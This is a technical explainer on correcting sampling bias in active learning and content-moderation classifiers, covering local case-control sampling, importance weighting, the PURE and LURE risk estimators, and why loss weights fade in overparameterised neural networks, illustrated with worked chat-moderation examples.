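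Weighting each example by the inverse of its selection probability removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier. Fithian and Hastie propose local case-control sampling, which needs a rough first model, the pilot. If the pilot gives an example probability *p* of being positive, the method keeps it with probability 1 − *p* if it is positive and *p* if it is negative. Examples with labels the pilot rated less likely are thus more likely to be kept. The method then trains a second model on the kept examples and adds the pilot's log-odds to that model's output to get the corrected estimate.

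Suppose the pilot gives every borderline message in the chat service a 10% chance of harm, when the true rate is 20%. The method keeps about 162 of the 180 harmful messages and 72 of the 720 benign ones, so the second model learns odds of 162 to 72, or 2.25. Multiplying these by the pilot's odds of 1 to 9 (the same as adding log-odds) gives odds of 0.25, or a 20% chance, which corrects the pilot's mistake. The method also saves a lot of computation. If the pilot gives plainly benign messages a 0.1% chance of harm, only about 9 of the 9,000 stay in the sample.

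Hard-example mining kept only the 180 harmful borderline messages. Local case-control sampling also keeps some unsurprising examples, with known probabilities, so its effect can be reversed.

When the model is too simple, the method still approaches the best model of that type as the data grow, provided the pilot does too. A fixed, poor pilot can leave some bias. In a simulation with 1% positives and a deliberately wrong model, the squared bias of the estimates was 0.005, compared with 0.15 for ordinary sampling by class and 0.023 for the weighted version, and the variance was also the lowest of the three. If the model is right and the pilot is good, the variance is exactly twice that of training on all the data, however small the sample. Keeping about three times as many examples reduces the extra variance to 20%.

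Local case-control sampling also helps when the classes are already roughly balanced. In a collection of 350,000 web pages, about 60% were spam, so sampling by class offered little benefit. The method still needed only about a tenth of the pages, because most were easy to classify.

This sampling method can't reduce the cost of labelling, because the chance of keeping an example depends on its label. A moderation team could use it to train a model with less computation on an archive that reviewers have already labelled, but not to choose which new messages to send to reviewers.

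### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI selected data for a classifier that covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In each round, the pipeline drew a large random set of production data and scored it with the latest model. Three parallel streams then chose examples to label. One chose at random, another chose at random among examples that scored above a threshold for some category, and the third used uncertainty sampling.

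The pipeline combined the three streams and reweighted the examples by certain metadata, with weights proportional to the square root of the sample count. If a common source supplied 10,000 examples and a rare one 100, this rule would reduce the ratio between them from 100:1 to 10:1. This increases variety without giving small sources as much weight as large ones.

In all three streams, examples are chosen by their text or at random, so the constant log-odds correction would be wrong here, as it was for the 400 messages.

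The random stream gives every message some chance of reaching a reviewer, including harmful ones that the model confidently classifies as benign and the other two streams therefore miss. It also provides an estimate of how common each harm is. It is little help with the rarest harms, though. Suppose a third of each round's 2,000 labels went to random messages. A kind of harm the model misses would turn up about three times per round if it made up 0.5% of traffic, but only about once in four rounds if it were as rare as self-harm, at 0.04%.

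Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds, each adding about 2,000 examples from 500,000 production samples.

| Category | Share of random selections | Share of active selections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
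| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| No harmful category | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

Active selection found between 10 and 22 times as many examples of each harm as random selection did, and the resulting classifier was better in every category. The highest ratio is imprecise because random selection found only about two messages with that harm (0.03% of roughly 6,000). The overall difference, about 40% harmful with active selection against 3.4% with random selection, is much more reliable. The experiment tested the three streams together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

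Altered proportions also caused errors on particular phrases. One version of the classifier labelled the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, after training on 21 examples that contained it, 17 of them harmful. Another version gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets. King and Zeng warn against letting the source of examples differ between classes, as it did here. A constant correction can't fix this distortion, because only some texts are affected.

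Markov and colleagues responded by adding contrasting examples. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a "black blanket", which made it harmless. The insulting word and the group's name then each appear in harmless examples, and only the combination is hateful. Adding 69,000 such examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where a perfect classifier scores 1.

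The templates helped correct a known confusion, but they couldn't replace labels from production traffic. The score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled production examples then helped far more than the templates had, raising the score for hateful content to 0.843 and the score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621.

### Moderation classifiers in 2025 and 2026

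Many recent classifiers train largely on public datasets and synthetic text, and their developers choose the class proportions. *StepGuard* (2026), which monitors AI agents, used 3,500 safe and 3,500 unsafe examples. The training set for *DT-Guard* (2026) was 55% safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language classifier, combined sources that ranged from 16% to 57% unsafe, and about a third of the combined data was unsafe. It also sampled its 31 categories of harm in roughly equal numbers, which increased the share of rare harms the most.

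The Qwen Team (2025) found in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that doubling the number of safe examples in a balanced set made its classifier more permissive, changing some borderline examples from unsafe to safe. The log-odds formula predicts this shift. Twice as many safe examples halve the odds of harm, so anything that previously scored between 50% and 67% falls below 50%, while clear cases keep their classification.

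Contrasting pairs have become common in training data for harm classifiers. The Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier would not treat the shared wording as a sign of harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) matches harmful examples with benign ones on related topics where possible. *Shieldstral* (2026) keeps the text fixed and changes the question, such as by asking whether a violent message contains some other kind of harm. These pairs supply hard negatives, which are often mislabelled in search data. *Shieldstral* also filters out examples whose labels look wrong, which is a sensible precaution.

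Anthropic sets the threshold separately from the training mix. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on harmful and harmless examples that a language model generated from written rules. To reduce false alarms, they added benign queries collected from contractors rather than from production traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of later versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This requires no estimate of *b*, because a constant shift in the scores would shift the threshold by the same amount.

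The result still depends on how closely the conversations used to set the threshold resemble the target population. Three systems with thresholds set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data that better represents that traffic.

A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that most refusals are correct. In Dobi and colleagues' calculation for labelling at Pinterest, if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, the same labeller would be wrong about only one flag in a thousand.

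Some platforms train on their own traffic. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a video moderation model at TikTok, where harmless content far outnumbers violations and the developers give the violations extra weight. The developers also treat their quality filters as biased sampling, because filters that remove noisy recordings remove more material in minority languages. They compare the data before and after filtering by region, language and type of violation. If some examples of a type remain, they can increase the weight of those examples, but if the filters have removed them all, they have to change the filters or collect more data.

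## Correcting selection with importance weights

The constant log-odds correction doesn't work for the chat service's 400 labelled messages. But the developers know how likely each message was to enter the labelled set, and that is enough to recover the true figures.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

Let *s* be 1 if an example enters the labelled set and 0 if it doesn't, *p* its selection probability, and *L* the model's loss on it. Suppose the developers multiply the loss on each labelled example by 1/*p* and count unlabelled examples as zero. The example's average contribution is then

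E[(*s*/*p*) × *L*] = *p* × (1/*p*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *L*.

With this weighting, each example contributes its own loss on average, however likely its selection was. Dividing the sum of the weighted losses by the population size therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the risk. The same argument applies to anything else a label reveals, such as whether a message is harmful. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), which uses random draws to decide which labels to buy within a budget, credits this weighting to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

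In the chat service, the weight for each group is its size divided by the number of labels it received.

| Group | Selection probability | Weight | Harmful in the labelled set | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly benign | 50 in 9,000 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 300 in 900 | 3 | 60 | 180 |
| Plainly harmful | 50 in 100 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| All | | | 110 | 280 |

The weighted count is 280 harmful messages in 10,000, or 2.8%. The weights also correct the estimated error rate of the classifier that flags only plain harm. Its 60 mistakes in the labelled set have a total weight of 180 out of 10,000, so the estimate is 1.8% instead of 15%.

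The method needs the true selection probabilities. If reviewers favoured borderline messages from senders with past complaints, some of those messages had more than a one-in-three chance of selection and others had less, so a weight of 3 is wrong for both. Every example also needs some chance of selection, a condition statisticians call positivity, because no weight can make up for examples that could never be selected. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) requires every selection probability to stay above some fixed positive number.

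### Where the precision comes from

The weighted estimate of the harmful share has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 400 random labels. Random sampling would need nearly 4,900 labels to be as precise. All the uncertainty in the weighted estimate comes from the borderline messages, which received 300 of the labels. In each of the other two groups, every message has the same label, so labeling more of them would not reduce the error.

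The best division of labels between groups, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its losses. In the chat service, this would put all 400 labels on borderline messages. However, nobody knows the standard deviations before labelling.

Suppose the automatic sorting is slightly worse than the developers believe, and 90 of the 9,000 messages sorted as plainly benign (1%) are harmful. A sample of 50 would miss all 90 about 60% of the time, and each one it did include would add 180 to the estimated count. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than random sampling would give. When the sample contained none of the 90, the developers would calculate a standard error of 0.2 points and have no warning that the true one was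 larger.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) guard against this when estimating a language model's accuracy. They group questions by how much a smaller model's ten answers disagree, guess each group's standard deviation from the smaller model's consistency, and add 0.75 to every guess. A guess can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets labels at more than about 1.7 times the rate of any other. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. This saving is much smaller than in the chat service, where two of the three groups were completely pure.

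### Deciding by coin flip

The chat service's developers fixed their selection probabilities in advance, but in active learning the probabilities change as labels arrive. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) showed that the weights still correct for the selection if the algorithm makes each choice at random and records the probability it used.

Examples arrive one at a time. For example number *t*, the algorithm looks at the input and at everything it has seen so far, and sets a probability *pₜ*. It then flips a coin that comes up heads with that probability. On heads, it requests the label and stores the example with a weight of 1/*pₜ*. On tails, it moves on to the next example. After *T* examples, the estimated loss of a classifier *h* is

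*L_T*(*h*) = (1/*T*) × Σ (*Qₜ*/*pₜ*) × *l*(*h*(*xₜ*), *yₜ*),

where *Qₜ* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, *l* is the loss on one example, and the sum runs over all *T* examples. The algorithm returns the classifier with the lowest estimated loss. The probability can depend on earlier labels but not on the label of the current example, which nobody has seen yet. The one-line derivation therefore applies to every term, and the estimate is unbiased for every classifier in the class.

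An unbiased estimate can still be far off if a few examples have enormous weights. The consistency theorem prevents this by requiring a minimum probability, *p*min, for every example. If the class contains *K* classifiers, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

|*L_T*(*h*) − *L*(*h*)| ≤ (√2/*p*min) × √[(ln *K* + ln(2/δ))/*T*],

where *L*(*h*) is its true risk. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, so the classifier with the lowest weighted loss approaches the best one in the class. Nothing in the theorem requires the class to contain the truth, which was the weak point of MacKay's argument for ignoring selection.

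The guarantee depends heavily on the minimum probability. With 100 classifiers, 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, the theorem puts every estimate within 1.3 percentage points of the truth if the algorithm labels everything. With a minimum probability of 0.1, the margin is 13 points, and getting it back to 1.3 would take 100 times as many examples. This is too pessimistic, because the variance of a weighted term grows only in proportion to 1/*p*, as Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues note in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010). They prove a bound that, for large samples, requires only about 10 times as many examples. Theorists still use the same set-up, with a coin flip and a minimum probability, as in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026).

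### Repairing the four-group example

In the four-group example, uncertainty sampling settled on a threshold of 50 because it never requested a label from group B. Suppose the loop processes 10,000 more examples. It labels all 500 from group C, where the model is uncertain, and labels each of the others with probability 0.1.

About 50 of the 500 examples in B get labels, and every label is +. The threshold at 50 misclassifies these 50 examples, while the best threshold, at 30.5, misclassifies 250 examples from C. A learner that counted every label once would therefore keep the threshold at 50, despite having labels from B. With weights, each label from B counts ten times, so the comparison becomes 500 mistakes against 250. These correspond to the true error rates of 5% and 2.5%, and the learner moves the threshold to 30.5.

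The repair requires about 1,450 labels, but 900 of them come from groups A and D, where they change nothing. A better rule would use fewer labels from those two groups without relying on advance knowledge that B was the problem.

### Setting the probability by disagreement

Beygelzimer and colleagues propose such a rule, which they call loss-weighting. Like the algorithm that Dasgupta describes, it keeps a list of the classifiers whose loss so far is close to the lowest, but it weights the losses instead of filling in missing labels. The allowance for staying on the list, Δ, shrinks as examples accumulate. The probability of requesting the next label is the largest difference in loss between any two survivors:

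*pₜ* = max [*l*(*f*(*xₜ*), *y*) − *l*(*g*(*xₜ*), *y*)],

taken over all pairs of survivors *f* and *g* and both possible labels *y*, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, let the loss be the distance between the predicted chance of harm and the truth (1 or 0). If the survivors' predictions for a message range from 10% to 40%, their losses differ by at most 0.3 whichever label is correct. The algorithm requests the label with probability 0.3 and, if it does, gives the message a weight of 3.3.

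If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the probability of requesting a label is 1 when any survivors disagree and 0 when they all agree. A probability of 0 violates the required minimum, but a separate theorem shows that the algorithm is still consistent. As before, labels for examples on which the survivors agree couldn't change their ranking. When survivors disagree, the weight is too small for any single example to dominate the comparison. With high probability, the best classifier is never eliminated, and every other survivor's risk exceeds the best classifier's by at most twice the allowance.

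Requesting labels in this way reduces the number needed to find the best surviving model, but those labels can't be used to estimate how often that model is wrong, because mistakes that all the survivors share are never counted. Developers who want that estimate still need to give every example a positive probability of being labeled.

In the four-group example, this algorithm also requests every label in B, but its allowance is very large. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the allowance is about 46 percentage points after 1,000 examples and 16 points after 10,000. By then, the surviving thresholds still disagree on about 37% of the population, including a third of A. The algorithm would need about half a million examples to drop the threshold at 50, which is only 2.5 points worse than the best. Because it returns the surviving threshold with the lowest weighted loss, it would return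 the right one much sooner, but it would request many unnecessary labels in the meantime.

The 2010 algorithm of Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues does not use the list. For each new example, it finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, then the best classifier that gives this example the opposite label. If the two have similar weighted errors, it always requests the label. Otherwise, it requests the label with a probability that falls as the gap between the errors grows but never reaches zero.

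With the settings from the paper's experiments, the algorithm would still label every example from B and C after 10,000 examples. For a point at 10, well inside A, the best opposing threshold has an error rate 30 percentage points higher, so the probability of labeling the point falls to about 13%. The algorithm can't permanently discard the best classifier, and because every labeling probability is positive, the labeled examples allow an unbiased estimate of any model's risk.

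### What the labels cost

Loss-weighting needs few labels when some classifier in the class is nearly perfect. The expected number of label requests over *T* examples is at most a constant times *L*\* × *T*, where *L*\* is the lowest achievable loss, plus a term that grows roughly with √*T*. The constant depends partly on the disagreement coefficient, which measures the size of the region where near-best classifiers disagree, relative to how far each of them differs from the best. The coefficient is small for threshold classifiers. Thresholds that each differ from the best one on at most 1% of the population all lie within 1% of the population on either side of it, so together they disagree on at most 2%.

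No algorithm can avoid the first term in every case. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this with a population in which one input is very common and has an obvious label, while the labels of the remaining inputs are split almost evenly. A learner can skip the common input, but it has to request many labels for each of the others to find out which label is slightly more frequent, and choosing examples carefully doesn't make those labels more informative.

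In that population, an active learner needs at least η times as many labels as random sampling, ignoring constants, where η is the lowest achievable error rate. Active learning might therefore need only one-fiftieth as many labels if the best classifier is wrong 2% of the time, but at least about one-fifth as many if it is wrong 20% of the time. A dataset of mostly disputed cases would be closer to the 20% example.

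Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. They requested fewer than a third of the 2,000 labels, and the classifier performed about as well as one trained on all of them. They also tried a version that needed less computation, in which ten decision trees trained on the first tenth of the data replaced the surviving classifiers. The request probability was 0.1 when the trees agreed and rose to 1 when they disagreed. Before training the final classifier, they removed the weights by keeping each labelled example with a probability proportional to its weight.

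| Dataset | Error with selected labels | Error with all labels | Share of labels requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75% |
| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 68% |
| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44% |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82% |

The error rates are similar, as one would expect from consistency. The table is weaker evidence that choosing which examples to label helped, because it doesn't include classifiers trained on a random 40% or 75% of the data. Training on a random subset might have worked just as well on some of these datasets.

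### Drawing from a fixed pool

Selecting examples by coin flip suits a stream of new examples, but most developers have a fixed pool and repeatedly pick one example from those left. Farquhar and colleagues show that simple importance weights fail in this setting.

Let *N* be the number of examples in the pool and *M* the number the developers will label. At draw *m*, the rule picks one of the remaining examples. Let *q*ₘ be the probability with which it picked that example, and *L*ₘ the loss on it. The natural estimate would be the average of *L*ₘ/(*Nq*ₘ) over the *M* draws.

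This is correct on average for the first draw. The second draw cannot pick the first example again, so its expected value is the pool's average loss minus the first example's share of it. The third draw leaves out two examples, and so on, so the estimate is too low. The shortfall doesn't disappear as the pool grows if the developers keep labelling the same fraction of it. Putting examples back after each draw would avoid this, but the developers would then train on duplicates.

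The solution is to add the missing losses back, since the developers already know them. At draw *m*, they calculate

*a*ₘ = *L*ₘ/(*Nq*ₘ) + (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₘ₋₁)/*N*.

The first part estimates the contribution of the examples still in the pool, and the second is the exact contribution of those already drawn. Each *a*ₘ is therefore an unbiased estimate by itself. Farquhar and colleagues call the average of all *M* of them the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. Collecting the terms for each example gives

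PURE = (1/*M*) × Σ [1/(*Nq*ₘ) + (*M* − *m*)/*N*] × *L*ₘ.

PURE has an odd feature. Earlier examples appear in more of the *a*ₘ, so they get more weight for no good reason. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes this imbalance by averaging the *a*ₘ unequally, with later draws counting for more:

LURE = (1/*M*) × Σ *v*ₘ × *L*ₘ, where

*v*ₘ = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*ₘ) − 1].

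At draw *m*, *N* − *m* + 1 examples are left, so the second bracket compares the probability the rule assigned to the example with its probability in a random draw. For 400 labels from a pool of 10,000, an example that was twice as likely to be chosen as in a random draw gets a weight of about 0.5, and one that was half as likely gets about 2.

The formula gives the expected weights in two simple cases. When points are drawn uniformly at random, *q*ₘ is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1), so the second bracket is zero and every weight is 1. With a single draw, *M* and *m* are both 1, so the first bracket equals 1 and the weight reduces to 1/(*Nq*), the ordinary inverse-probability weight.

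A pool of four examples, all of which the developers eventually label in random order, shows the difference between the three methods.

| Draw | Simple weight | PURE weight | LURE weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |

If a model got all four wrong, simple weighting would give an error rate of 62.5%, even though the developers had every label. PURE would give the right answer here, but it would count a mistake on the first example seven times as much as one on the last, while LURE weights the two equally. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's variance is no higher than PURE's, under a condition that sensible selection rules should meet, and they recommend using LURE in every case.

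The LURE weights add up to *M* only on average, although the appendix to their paper states that they always do. If the rule gives one example in a pool of ten a 50% chance of being drawn first, and the developers stop after drawing it, its weight is 0.2. A model that is wrong about everything would then have an estimated error rate of 20%. The estimate is still unbiased, because other draws would give figures above 100%, but a single run can produce an implausible result.

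### The best way to draw

The ideal rule for measuring a fixed model's risk picks each remaining example with probability proportional to its loss. If one example is drawn, its weight is 1/(*Nq*), where *q* is its loss divided by the pool's total loss. Multiplying the example's loss by this weight gives the total loss divided by *N*, which is the pool's average loss. The estimate is therefore exact after one label, whichever example is drawn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule PURE and LURE are exact for any number of draws, as long as losses can't be negative.

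Nobody can follow the ideal rule for measurement, because it requires knowing all the losses, and anyone who knew them would not need to estimate their average. But the rule explains why selecting hard examples can improve a measurement. A good rule selects examples with large losses more often and gives them smaller weights, so the weighted losses vary less than the original ones. The ideal rule for training depends instead on how strongly each example would change the model's parameters, so a sample that is excellent for measuring a model may be less useful for training one.

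In practice, developers use a second model to predict the losses. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which draws each example with a probability proportional to √E[*L*²], with the expectation taken under the second model's predictions. The square root gives more draws to examples with low predicted loss than a rule proportional to the expected loss would. Suppose the second model gives borderline messages in the chat service a 20% chance of being misclassified and all other messages a 0.1% chance. A rule proportional to the expected loss would send 95% of draws to borderline messages. The square-root rule sends 58% there and 41% to the plainly benign group, so developers would find out much sooner if the second model was wrong about that group.

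They also use cheap predicted labels to reduce the variance further. A strong model predicts a label for every example in the pool, and the developers calculate the loss that each predicted label would imply. They know the average of these predicted losses over the whole pool, so they can see whether the examples they happened to draw have unusually high or low ones, and adjust for it. In symbols, they apply the LURE weights to

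*L*ₘ − λ × (predicted loss on the example − average predicted loss over the pool),

where λ controls the strength of the adjustment. The term in brackets averages to zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the predictions are poor. At the best λ, the variance falls by a share ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the adjustment. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance. With an unhelpful model or a badly chosen λ, the adjustment can increase the variance instead.

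Results with language models have been mixed. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses LURE to evaluate them. When Liu and colleagues adapted that approach to models that write out full answers, it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights. If the second model was confident about a question that was hard for the tested model, the question had a low selection probability, and in the rare cases when it was selected, its weight dominated the estimate. Their grouped sampling avoids this because every question in a group has the same weight.

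### Making a fixed rule random

Plain uncertainty sampling has no usable selection probabilities because, at each step, it picks the most uncertain example with probability 1 and every other example with probability 0. Setting *q* = 1 in the LURE formula doesn't help. With 400 labels from a pool of 10,000, the weights would average about 0.02, so a model that was wrong on all 400 would appear to have an error rate of about 2%.

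Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make such a rule random. One is the softmax function, which turns uncertainty scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). The constant τ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. If two examples have scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the first is about 7 times as likely to be drawn when τ is 0.2, and about 500 million times as likely when τ is 0.02. With the smaller τ, the second example has a positive probability in theory but practically no chance of being drawn, so developers need to check the smallest probabilities as well as the formula.

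The other way is to draw at random from the whole remaining pool with some small probability ε, and otherwise follow the original rule. This guarantees every example a minimum chance of being selected. But if ε is 0.1, about 360 of 400 labels will come from the original rule, each with a LURE weight of 0.04 or less, and about 40 will come from random draws, with weights of nearly 10. The risk estimate then depends almost entirely on the 40 random labels, though the other 360 may still be useful for training.

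Combining the two ideas works better. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues start from a rule that already spreads its probability over many examples, then mix in a small uniform share ε, which limits the damage if the second model is badly wrong. For the classifier with a 1.8% error rate, 400 labels and ε = 0.1, their bound keeps the standard error below about 2.2 percentage points, however poor the second model's guesses. Random sampling would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the method can do worse than random sampling in the worst case, but a good second model should bring the error well below the bound.

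Whichever rule developers use, they have to save each example's selection probability when they draw the example. That probability depends on the model at that moment and on which examples were still in the pool, so it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Examples with no chance of selection

If a rule could never have chosen some of the examples, the weighted estimate has a bias that Farquhar and colleagues calculate exactly. Let *I* be the set of such examples. Both PURE and LURE then have the expected value

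*r* − E[(1/*N*) × Σ *Lₙ*], with the sum running over the examples in *I*,

where *r* is the true risk. In other words, the estimate treats the model as if it made no mistakes on any of them. The bias is small if the excluded examples are few or the model handles them well, but the labelled data contain no evidence of either.

In the four-group example, suppose the rule gives B a probability of zero and samples the other groups properly. The threshold at 50 makes all its mistakes in B, so its estimated error is 0% instead of 5%. The estimate for the threshold at 30.5 is correct, at 2.5%. The weighted data would favour the worse threshold, and collecting more data would only make the developers more confident in it.

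Developers who have collected labels with a fixed rule can still correct the estimate by labelling a random sample of the points the rule did not select. Suppose the loop has labelled 400 points from C in a pool of 10,000, and the developers now label 100 of the remaining 9,600 at random. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 96 and each of the original 400 a weight of 1, which is the same calculation as for a single *a*ₘ in PURE. About five of the new labels would come from B and together count as roughly 500 examples, which is usually enough to move the threshold to the right place.

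## When importance weights do not help

Correcting the training loss with importance weights improves simple models, as expected, but it often makes no difference to neural networks or slightly harms them.

### Weighted training in simple and flexible models

Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively chosen examples, with and without their PURE and LURE weights. One model was a straight line fitted to nonlinear data. The selection rule favoured unusual points, which pulled the unweighted line away from most of the data. The weighted line needed only a few labels to come close to the line that labels for the whole pool would have produced.

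The other model was a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each of its roughly 80,000 parameters. It learned to recognize handwritten digits from a version of MNIST with classes of unequal size and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the estimated risk and lowered its variance, but the network trained with them did slightly worse on test images. The same happened with balanced digits and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). The weights made little difference for a network that used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

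Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias, which comes from overfitting. Active learning picks hard examples, so the unweighted training loss overstates the risk. Overfitting has the opposite effect. Suppose a network's true error rate is 10%, selection adds 4 percentage points to the training error, and overfitting subtracts 5. The training error is then 9%, close to the true rate. Weights would remove the 4 points added by selection and leave an estimate of 5%.

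The measurements fit this account fairly well. For the straight line, overfitting was small compared with the selection bias, so removing that bias helped. For the network on MNIST, the two were similar in size and opposite in sign. On the clothing pictures, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias. By this account, the weights should have made no difference there, but the weighted network did slightly worse.

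The account also has a gap, because a more accurate training loss does not necessarily produce a better model. For example, adding 4 points to the estimated error of every possible model would not change which one looks best. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on hard examples acts as improvised regularisation (a restraint on overfitting), but the biases' opposite signs and similar sizes don't establish that.

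In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested whether overfitting cancels the benefit of the weights. They used a depth uncertainty network, which averages the predictions of shallower and deeper versions of itself and relies more on the shallow versions when data are scarce. Because this network overfits less, it should gain from the weights if the explanation is right. On nine regression datasets, including house prices and the strength of concrete, it overfitted less than a dropout network, and the LURE weights removed the selection bias from its estimated risk. But training with the weights did not change its loss on test data.

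They propose that the weights reduce bias but increase variance. A model trained on a few heavily weighted examples depends more on which examples were chosen, and the added variance can offset the reduction in bias. On this view, overfitting is a form of variance, so it adds to the total error and cannot cancel a bias. Weights help when fitting a straight line because a few points are enough to determine its position, so the extra variance is small. This doesn't conflict with the lower variance that Farquhar and colleagues measured on MNIST, because they measured the variance of the estimated risk for a fixed model, not the variance of the trained models.

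The test is less decisive than it looks because it requires the selection bias to be much larger than the overfitting, and the paper describes the overfitting as the larger of the two in one passage and the smaller in another. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), by the same researchers, also reports that these networks overfitted less than dropout networks only on the datasets where they predicted better. The variance explanation is the more coherent of the two, but Murray and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

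### Networks that fit every training example

Separate research suggests a simpler reason why weights might do little. Weights matter when a model has to make some mistakes, because they determine which mistakes add most to the loss. In the four-group example, every threshold misclassified either B or part of C, and the weights determined which. A large network can fit all its training examples, so it doesn't have to trade one error for another.

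Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of this effect had disappeared. The effect stayed small even when they reversed 5% of the training labels, because the network memorised the wrong labels.

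The explanation involves the margin *m*, the score by which a model favours the correct label. For large margins, the usual logarithmic loss is close to e^−*m*. Multiplying it by a weight *w* gives

*w* × e^−*m* = e^−(*m* − ln *w*).

A weight of 180, the largest in the chat service's labelled set, therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.2 from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 5, but a negligible one when they are in the hundreds. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing and the weights have less and less effect.

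*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. The weights change only how fast it converges. If no boundary separates some of the examples, the weights still determine the solution for that part of the data.

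A similar result holds for the squared loss, where the scores do not grow without limit. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves it first for linear models, whose parameters move at each training step by a linear combination of the training inputs. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every label, so weighted and unweighted training both end there. Zhai and colleagues extend the proof to very wide networks and to methods that change the weights during training, including those that keep raising the weight of high-loss examples. Hard-example mining by reweighting can therefore lose its effect too.

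### When weights regain their effect

These results describe training that continues almost indefinitely. For separable data, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the final boundary. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases with the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune such a model for three or four passes, so weights can have a considerable effect on ordinary fine-tuning.

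In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show how weights affect the early stages of training. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150. It separated the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all of these by step 70.

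In their simplified model, where common classes have *R* times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √*R* times as long to learn as the first, or about 3.2 times as long for *R* = 10. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce this ratio to about 1.1, and it never exceeds 1.42 however large *R* is. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so the benefit lasts only if training stops early enough.

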